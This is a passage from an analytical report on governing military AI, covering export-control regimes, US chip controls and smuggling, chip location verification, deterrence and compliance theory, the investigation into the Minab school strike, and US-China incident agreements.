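| Software and AI | Software for listed goods, but no general entry for AI models | Some software for listed equipment | Software for listed missiles and drones |

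All three groups decide by consensus, and none has sanctions for a member that ignores its list. Each government grants or refuses its own licences, so other members could not stop the United States when it decided in 2020 to treat slower large drones more leniently than the missile regime's strictest category requires, or when it loosened its policy again in 2025.

The missile regime mostly does not cover small drones like those at Zaporizhzhia because their range is short. The Wassenaar list covers small drones built for military use, but not hobby drones that soldiers have fitted with grenades and image-recognition software. It also exempts software generally available to the public.

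Russia, a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, has blocked most additions to the group's control list since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In response, the United States, Britain, Japan and several EU members introduced nearly identical national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment in 2024. The US also waived some lic requirements for countries with matching rules. These national controls avoid Russia's veto, but they apply only in countries that adopt them, and other members have no agreed list covering the new items.

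The Australia Group has done better with the same loose structure. Governments founded it after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons, some of them made with ingredients from Western companies. Its members control exports of more ingredients and equipment than the chemical weapons treaty lists. If one member refuses a sale, another must consult it before approving essentially the same sale. The group helps members keep their promise under the chemical and biological weapons bans not to assist anyone in making these weapons.

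National courts can punish sellers, which the group cannot do itself. In the 1980s, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq large amounts of thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005. Still, the group works largely because almost no government admits to wanting chemical or biological weapons. Members that want military AI themselves will find it harder to agree on who should be denied it.

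### American controls on AI chips

Export controls on algorithms would be hard to enforce, as Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote in 2020. They suggested controlling AI chips, the machines that make them, or the cloud services that run on them. The United States has since tried all of these.

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to China. It said the aim was to limit China's ability both to buy such chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The first rule depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower links for China. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by measuring a chip's performance relative to its size instead. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to make it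 harder to reroute chips to China.

Chinese companies then rented chips they could no longer buy. In the January 2025 *EMERGENCY EDITION* of ChinaTalk, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide in early 2024.

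The Biden administration responded that month with a worldwide licensing rule. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), the rule gave close allies almost free access to chips, gave China and other arms-embargoed states none, and set national quotas for dozens of countries in between. A data-centre company from the middle group could get more than six times its country's quota if it met American security and compliance standards. This would have been a large test of offering technology in return for good conduct, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

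In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions:

- Sales to China may not exceed half the number of the same chips sold to customers in the United States, or delay American orders.
- The buyer may not put the chips to military use, and must screen anyone who uses them remotely.
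- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the exporter claims, but it cannot confirm what happens to the chip in China. BIS wrote only that it would confirm the relevant certifications of the buyer's promises by "any methods it deems appropriate".

The conditions were hardly tested, because China became the main obstacle to sales. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that by May 2026 the US had approved ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but they held off buying after guidance from the Chinese government. Chinese officials reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities, since the chips had to pass through the United States first. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia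 sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. The US never allowed sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

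### Controlling use after delivery

The newest American rule, which BIS released on 16 November 2026, comes closer to a code of conduct because it covers how a data centre uses its chips after buying them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company headquartered in China, or in another restricted country, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner must ask for permission at that point.

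A chip's units are its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as about 16,000 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, which matches the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need about a year to do the 10^25 calculations used to train one of the most powerful models of 2024.

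That would seriously slow a Chinese company that wanted to train a leading model. But the limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones, so a company might be able to rent 700 chips in each of several unlinked data centres. It could also run an existing model for military planning on far fewer than 750 chips.

The rule makes suppliers do much of the checking. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

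### Smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. A 2025 CNAS study estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did in 2024. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Typically a shell company in a country such as Malaysia buys the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

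In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It had indicted three Chinese nationals the previous November over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals worth over $100 million each. The Senate's bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information.

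Investigations can move slowly, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is still investigating.

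Nvidia visited one of Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia, but Megaspeed didn't let it open certain boxes. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* adds that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell finished systems to data centres, so it knows little about where the chips go after the first sale. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion, but he later conceded that someone was smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

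### Chips that report their location

A location check would let officials look for missing chips without opening boxes. Transformer describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

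For example, if a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Smugglers can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so they can't make a chip in Shenzhen seem to be in Malaysia unless they copy its secret key onto another device.

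A chip in its approved location may appear too far away if the network is busy, and a chip that smugglers have taken offline won't reply. Officials would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to inspect the site. The location check also can't detect remote access, because a chip that a Chinese company rents remotely is still in its approved location.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. But the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. The same day, the server maker Gigabyte said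 it had shipped the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia.

The Chip Security Act would require location or inventory tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law in early December. The same package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

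### What export controls can't do

Export controls mostly limit who can get a technology. The American chip rules would not have affected the Minab strike, because the United States was using its own software on its own computers. A code of conduct has to apply to lawful owners too, including the states that write the export rules.

Cheap parts are also hard to control. Since 2022, US rules have restricted exports to Russia of electronics like the minicomputers in the Zaporizhzhia drones, but the drones' makers still got them.

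Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall or disable the copies people have made. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. The January 2025 rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and BIS has since dropped the control. American rules also couldn't stop a Chinese company such as Moonshot AI from publishing its own models.

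Conditions of sale therefore work best for a complete weapon that needs regular maintenance from its maker. They are much weaker for cheap components, and the licence terms of a published model can hardly be enforced.

### Is delay worth the cost?

Supporters of chip controls accept many of these limits but argue that the resulting delay could give governments a few years to negotiate rules before every army has the same systems. There is some evidence that the controls hold back Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In June 2025 a senior US official estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, would produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The official had an interest in defending the controls, but Chinese companies also pay smugglers and rent computers abroad,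 which they would have little reason to do if they could easily buy equally good chips at home.

Nvidia and its competitor AMD argue that controls speed up China's own chip industry, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Both companies have an interest in making this argument because they want to sell to China. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, raised about $1.1 billion when it went public in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Huawei's chips had improved significantly since 2022 but were still slower than Nvidia's. Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, so the controls can't explain all of this growth, but they probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers. China's reluctance to let in the H200 suggests that it is now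 willing to give up some immediate computing power for independence.

None of this shows that the controls have slowed the Chinese army's use of AI. Armies need far fewer chips than companies that train leading models, and can probably get first choice of the domestic supply.

The case for leverage is stronger when the supplier asks for something limited, as BIS did when it demanded checks on Chinese companies. It is weaker when the supplier wants a rival to give up something important, or treats the controls as something to sell. In August 2025 Trump said Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export approvals. The H200 permission came with a 25 per cent duty. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, the US suspended for a year a rule extending its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already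 on it, as Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. China suspended new controls on rare-earth minerals as part of the same truce.

Such bargains make it harder to use export controls to enforce a code of conduct, though they may be good trade policy. A buyer that expects to negotiate its way out of a ban has less reason to keep the promises in its end-user statement.

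## What can follow a breach

An exporter's government can cut off a buyer on its own suspicion. Most other responses to a breach need the support of several governments, a court or the members of an association, who will usually want evidence first. A fair procedure has five steps:

1. *Establish the facts:* Did the act happen, and did it break the rule?
2. *Attribute it:* Who did it, and on whose orders?
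3. *Hear the accused:* They may have an innocent explanation or better evidence.
4. *Choose a response:* This can be anything from a private question to a trial.
5. *Restore compliance:* Someone checks that the conduct has stopped and won't recur.

Revill and colleagues add that a judgment also depends on how serious the alleged breach is, who makes the accusation, and the surrounding politics. An investigating body therefore has to seem impartial, or the accused can dismiss its findings as those of a rival.

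| Response | What it involves | Is it open for a non-binding code? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The accused explains, and the parties look for a remedy | Yes |
| Publicity | Governments or others name the violator | Yes |
| Loss of contracts | A customer or supplier stops dealing with the violator | Yes, if the contract allows it |
| Loss of membership | An association suspends or expels the violator | Yes, if the code has an association |
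| Sanctions | A government freezes assets, bans travel or limits trade | Yes, under that government's own laws |
| Reciprocal conduct | The other side stops following the rule too | Yes, within the law of war |
| State liability | The violating state must stop and make amends | Only if the act also broke binding law |
| Criminal trial | A court punishes individuals | Only if the act was also a crime |

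The legal status of a rule also limits how strongly other states can respond to a breach. Any state may do something unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats. A state that is the victim of a breach of binding law may also take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its legal duties towards the violator until the violator complies. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. Breaking a non-binding code doesn't justify them.

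### How large a penalty has to be

In the simplest model of deterrence, a state or company compares what it would gain from a breach, G, with the penalty, F, multiplied by the chance p that someone detects the breach. The breach isn't worthwhile if

p × F > G, or equivalently F > G/p.

Inspectors who sampled a hypothetical army's drones had a 66 per cent chance of detecting a breach, so the penalty must exceed 1.5 times the gain to deter one. When they overlooked half of the forbidden programs, their chance fell to 40 per cent, and the penalty must exceed 2.5 times the gain.

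The formula assumes that a penalty always follows detection. If other states punish only three in ten of the breaches they detect, a 66 per cent chance of detection becomes a 20 per cent chance of punishment, and the penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter a breach. Violators may also give less weight to a penalty that arrives years later, as Syria's loss of voting rights did.

The formula also assumes that the violator keeps its gain. If it has to give the gain back when caught, the condition becomes F > G(1 − p)/p, and when p is 66 per cent, a penalty of about half the gain is enough. A company can lose a contract it won by cheating, but an army that takes a town with a forbidden weapon will probably keep the town.

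Another way to deter a breach is to make it less rewarding. Fujimoto and Benz include a diagram in which a state deters attackers either by threatening unacceptable consequences or by showing that an attack is unlikely to succeed. Good defences against drones, for example, would reduce what an army could gain by using forbidden autonomous drones.

Nobody can measure these quantities well, and leaders may misjudge all of them. The model also treats every breach as a deliberate choice.

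### Do violators need punishment or help?

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they negotiated them to suit their own interests. They attributed most breaches to unclear rules, a lack of money or skill to carry them out, or the time that change takes, rather than to deliberate choice. Punishment does little about any of these problems, and sanctions also hurt the states that impose them. Chayes and Chayes preferred regular reports, help with resolving disputes, technical assistance, and persistent questions that a government has to answer.

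The record of arms control partly supports them. Revill and colleagues found that serious violations of the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are rare, and that states have sometimes underestimated how much work a treaty requires at home. The United States and Russia both missed the deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, but finished later without being punished for the delay.

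George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in the article *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only show that treaties demand little. Almost every driver would obey a speed limit of 200 km/h, but this wouldn't show that speed limits need no police. They called an agreement "deep" if it makes states behave very differently from how they would without it. A deep agreement gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

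The two views suggest different responses to different breaches. If a small army buys a targeting system and doesn't know how to test it, other states should offer training and a test site. If a large army secretly switches on a forbidden targeting mode because it is losing a war, training won't help. Most current codes on military AI are shallow, so good compliance with them wouldn't show that a strict ban could survive without penalties.

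### The UN norms on cyber operations

States have already tried to limit hostile software with a non-binding code. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' conduct in cyberspace. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that break international law and intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. The norms did not create a body to investigate breaches.

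On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence for this attack and two larger ones.

| Attack | Damage | Public attribution | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destroyed data at companies and hospitals worldwide, at a cost the White House put at $10 billion | February 2018, by the United States, Britain and several allies | American sanctions in 2018, EU sanctions and American criminal charges in 2020 |
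| Viasat, February 2022 | Cut satellite internet in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe as Russia invaded | May 2022, by the EU, Britain, the United States and others | No major separate penalty, amid much wider sanctions over the invasion |

Allied governments took about eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya but less than three to blame it for the Viasat attack. Penalties remained small. The six Russian officers named in the American charges are unlikely to face trial unless they travel to a country that would hand them over. Russia attacked Viasat's network despite the earlier penalties, which evidently didn't outweigh what it expected to gain at the start of an invasion.

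The norms may have prevented other attacks that nobody knows about. They also gave governments an agreed standard to cite when accusing Russia. Russia joined a consensus that reaffirmed the norms in 2021, while denying responsibility for the attacks.

Attribution also depends on who the victim's allies are. In October 2021 a cyberattack disabled petrol stations across Iran. Iranian officials suspected Israel and the United States, but no group of governments jointly attributed the attack. If a code on military AI relied on allies to make accusations, many victims would get no response.

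### The code for private security firms

A code for private security companies has stronger enforcement because customers can make it a condition of a contract. In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 people in Baghdad's Nisour Square, according to Iraqi investigators. Three years later, 58 companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which limits when guards may use force and requires companies to vet and train them.

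About 700 companies had signed the code by 2013, when signing required almost nothing of them. That year, companies, governments and civil-society groups set up an association in Geneva to oversee the code, but only about 135 companies joined at first. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have expected this, because membership required much more than a signature.

To get certified, a member must have an outside auditor confirm that it meets a recognised management standard, and must give the association further information about its human-rights risks. The association also makes field visits and asks for yearly self-assessments. Anyone can complain about a member. The association usually directs people to the company's own complaints procedure. It can examine whether that procedure is fair, but it can't award compensation. Its board can suspend or expel a company that won't correct its conduct.

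Most of the suspensions it has announced seem to concern unpaid fees, missing reports or late certification, not violence. This may be because certified firms behave well, or because people harmed by guards in a war zone seldom complain to an office in Geneva.

Membership matters because some customers insist on it. The US State Department requires it for its main contracts to guard diplomats, and Swiss law requires it of security companies that work abroad from Switzerland. An expelled company could therefore lose its business, whereas a software engineer expelled from an engineers' association usually wouldn't lose their job. But the code hardly affects companies whose customers don't care about it. Russia's Wagner Group never joined, and the governments that hired it didn't ask it to.

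The association also doesn't replace criminal courts. An American jury convicted four of the Blackwater guards in 2014, one of them of murder, but President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

Defence ministries could enforce a code for AI companies in the same way, by buying targeting software only from certified suppliers. That would give companies a reason to keep records and test their products properly. It would do less to prevent misuse, because the soldiers who use the software work for the ministry that signs the contract. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, has been using its contracts to make suppliers drop their limits.

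### What is known about the Minab strike

The evidence about what happened in the Minab case is good, but the accused is the world's strongest military power. The school that American missiles hit on 28 February 2026 had been separate from the neighbouring naval base for years. Satellite images show finished walls and new entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) adds that online maps labelled the school, which had its own website.

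Within days of the strike on the school in Minab, American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. An Israeli official said Israel was attacking western Iran while the United States attacked the south, where Minab is. In March, a preliminary inquiry confirmed American responsibility. President Trump had first blamed Iran, and in July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

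The number of deaths is less certain. In April, the prosecutor in Minab gave the most detailed count: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, an unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

| Source of the count | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, March (Stewart and Ali) | Not given | 150 pupils |
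| American press reports, March (The Week) | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Iranian authorities (Wan and colleagues) | 168 | More than 110 |
| Prosecutor in Minab, April (DeCamp) | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg investigation, September (Los Angeles Times) | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The United States has not confirmed any of these numbers. An Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) doubted the early counts, partly because residents had mentioned 65 boys at a supposed girls' school. The prosecutor, who also works for the Iranian state, later counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, so boys were evidently there. The later counts agree that about 120 children died, and the exact number doesn't affect whether the strike was lawful.

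### How much of the error was due to AI?

Wan and colleagues blame both the Maven software, for processing stale data, and the people who deferred to it. They rely on a Military Times investigation, and evidence published since then suggests the software played a smaller part. According to the New York Times, the wrong label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, so staff using paper instead of software could have received the same label.

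The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst detected changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Maven could not have used that note unless someone had connected the two systems.

Officials who took part in the internal investigation say some staff relied too much on Maven, though it isn't clear why they expected it to flag old intelligence. Maven's speed also mattered, because the administration wanted an overwhelming first attack and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. So AI probably contributed to the error by helping people work faster than they could check. Nothing published so far shows that an algorithm misidentified the school or chose it without human approval.

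### The American investigation

In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to lead a formal investigation. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." By September the investigation had been nearly finished for months, according to officials involved, but the Department had published nothing. It had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

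According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would not come out before the elections. The Department had still not released it by early December.

Congress has tried several ways to get the report. In June, senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted it, according to ABC News. The House's draft defence bill would require the Department to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. A fixed date would work better, because under that wording the Department can keep saying that the investigation is still going on.

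Members of Congress have also had trouble checking in person. The Atlantic, as relayed by the Russian news site 72news, reports that since March the Department has not supported congressional visits to Central Command's area without Hegseth's personal approval. The Department refused requests from Senators Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican.

On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee, which effectively ended the attempt in this Congress. One article accused him of dismantling legally required protections for civilians, and cited Minab. Hegseth said the operations were lawful. Outlook India's *Pete Hegseth Impeachment* points out that the vote was not a finding on his conduct. Democrats take control of the House in January and have promised vigorous investigations, according to NPR's *House votes to effectively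 end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026). Once in control, they will be able to subpoena the report.

### Who could be held responsible?

The UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in another strike the same day. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission's report isn't binding but could help later cases in international courts.

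A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. If they break international law, the state must end the breach, make amends and, where necessary, offer assurances that it won't happen again. An honest mistake doesn't break the rule on precautions if the attacker did everything feasible to check the target. In Minab, the public maps, the satellite images and the analyst's note suggest that more checking was feasible.

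Iran would still struggle to find a court to hear its case. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Iran had relied on two civil aviation conventions, which wouldn't apply to a school, and on a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. The United States announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2018.

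The United States has also paid for a mistake much like the one in Minab. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had the wrong location for the intended target, and out-of-date databases did not show the embassy there. Washington apologised, paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families, and agreed to pay $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. China could put far more pressure on Washington than Iran can, which probably explains much of the difference between the two cases.

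Individual guilt is harder to establish than state responsibility. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular person intended an unlawful attack or, under some courts' case law, recklessly ignored the risk of one. The mission said the failure "went beyond negligence", which suggests recklessness, but the mistakes were spread among analysts, planners and the officials who cut the civilian-harm teams. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for this war, but prosecutors could then investigate Iranian crimes too.

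American military courts can try soldiers but rarely do so over targeting errors. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Department disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. It published a redacted report within seven months, but it has kept the Minab report secret for longer than that.

### What the codes would have required

Most of the codes that governments and companies have written for military AI would not have prevented the strike on the school, even if everyone had followed them.

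| Rule | What it would have required | Would it have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Everything feasible to verify the target | Probably, if staff had followed it |
| The Department's AI principles (2020) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Unclear, because it names no particular check |
| Directive 3000.09 | Nothing, because Maven doesn't fire weapons | No |
| US-led political declaration (2023) | Training against automation bias | Perhaps, if staff had stopped expecting Maven to flag old data |
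| Possible treaty on autonomous weapons | Nothing, because people approved the target | No |
| Anthropic's two limits | Nothing, because this was neither mass surveillance nor autonomous warfare | No |
| House bill of July 2026 | A second source that doesn't use AI, if the target counted as AI-generated | Yes, if that source was recent |

The Department revised its targeting doctrine in April, after the strike. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text says the military must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and that commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use. It also envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a person only monitors it. The Minab target had human oversight, so the warning alone would not have been enough.

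NDTV also mentions a much more specific idea from targeting experts to automatically check each proposed target against public sites such as Google Maps. This check would probably have flagged the school, since online maps showed it. An auditor could easily find out whether staff had run it.

Such a rule would also make deterrence more useful. A larger penalty for hitting a school would have made little difference, because the United States gained nothing by hitting it and the attackers thought they were attacking a naval base. Planners did save time by checking less. Commanders are more likely to leave time for checks if they face a penalty for every missing one, whether or not anyone dies.

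Chayes and Chayes could cite the broken link between databases as a problem that calls for technical repair more than legal judgment. Their theory fits the staff cuts less well, because the Department had the capacity to review targets for civilian harm and chose to reduce it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the re-checking function Palantir added to Maven has already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't tell whether this function is enough to restore compliance while the Department withholds its account of the causes.

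### Agreements on incidents

Rivals sometimes agree in advance on how to handle dangerous accidents, so that they can talk before they know who was to blame. The best-known example is the May 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent incidents at sea. Their warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days.

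Under the agreement, ships must keep far enough apart to avoid collisions, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. The navies report incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them. These meetings bring together officers who can recognise a dangerous manoeuvre, and they mostly keep complaints out of the newspapers.

The agreement has no inspectors or penalties, but serious incidents reportedly fell from about 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the mid-1970s. Better relations between the two countries may explain part of the drop. The rules were also easy to apply, because both crews could see when a ship came too close, and neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident. The rules didn't prevent deliberate confrontation. In 1988, Soviet vessels intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute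 over the right to sail there.

The United States and China have had more trouble with such arrangements. In 1998 they agreed to hold regular talks on maritime safety, but China cancelled a round in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The maritime talks resumed in 2024.

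On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI, Axios reported. Such a channel could help if, for example, a Chinese naval drone with faulty software approached an American ship. China could warn that it had lost control of the drone, and the American captain might then not treat its approach as an attack.

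That would work only if the people answering the call could reach the unit concerned within minutes. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. This is harder than defining a near-collision, because a crew can't see whether software or an officer steered the drone. China might hesitate to admit a fault that the US Navy could exploit, or falsely blame software for a deliberate provocation. Regular meetings between technical officers would help, because the officers could compare logs after an incident and learn how far to trust each other's explanations.
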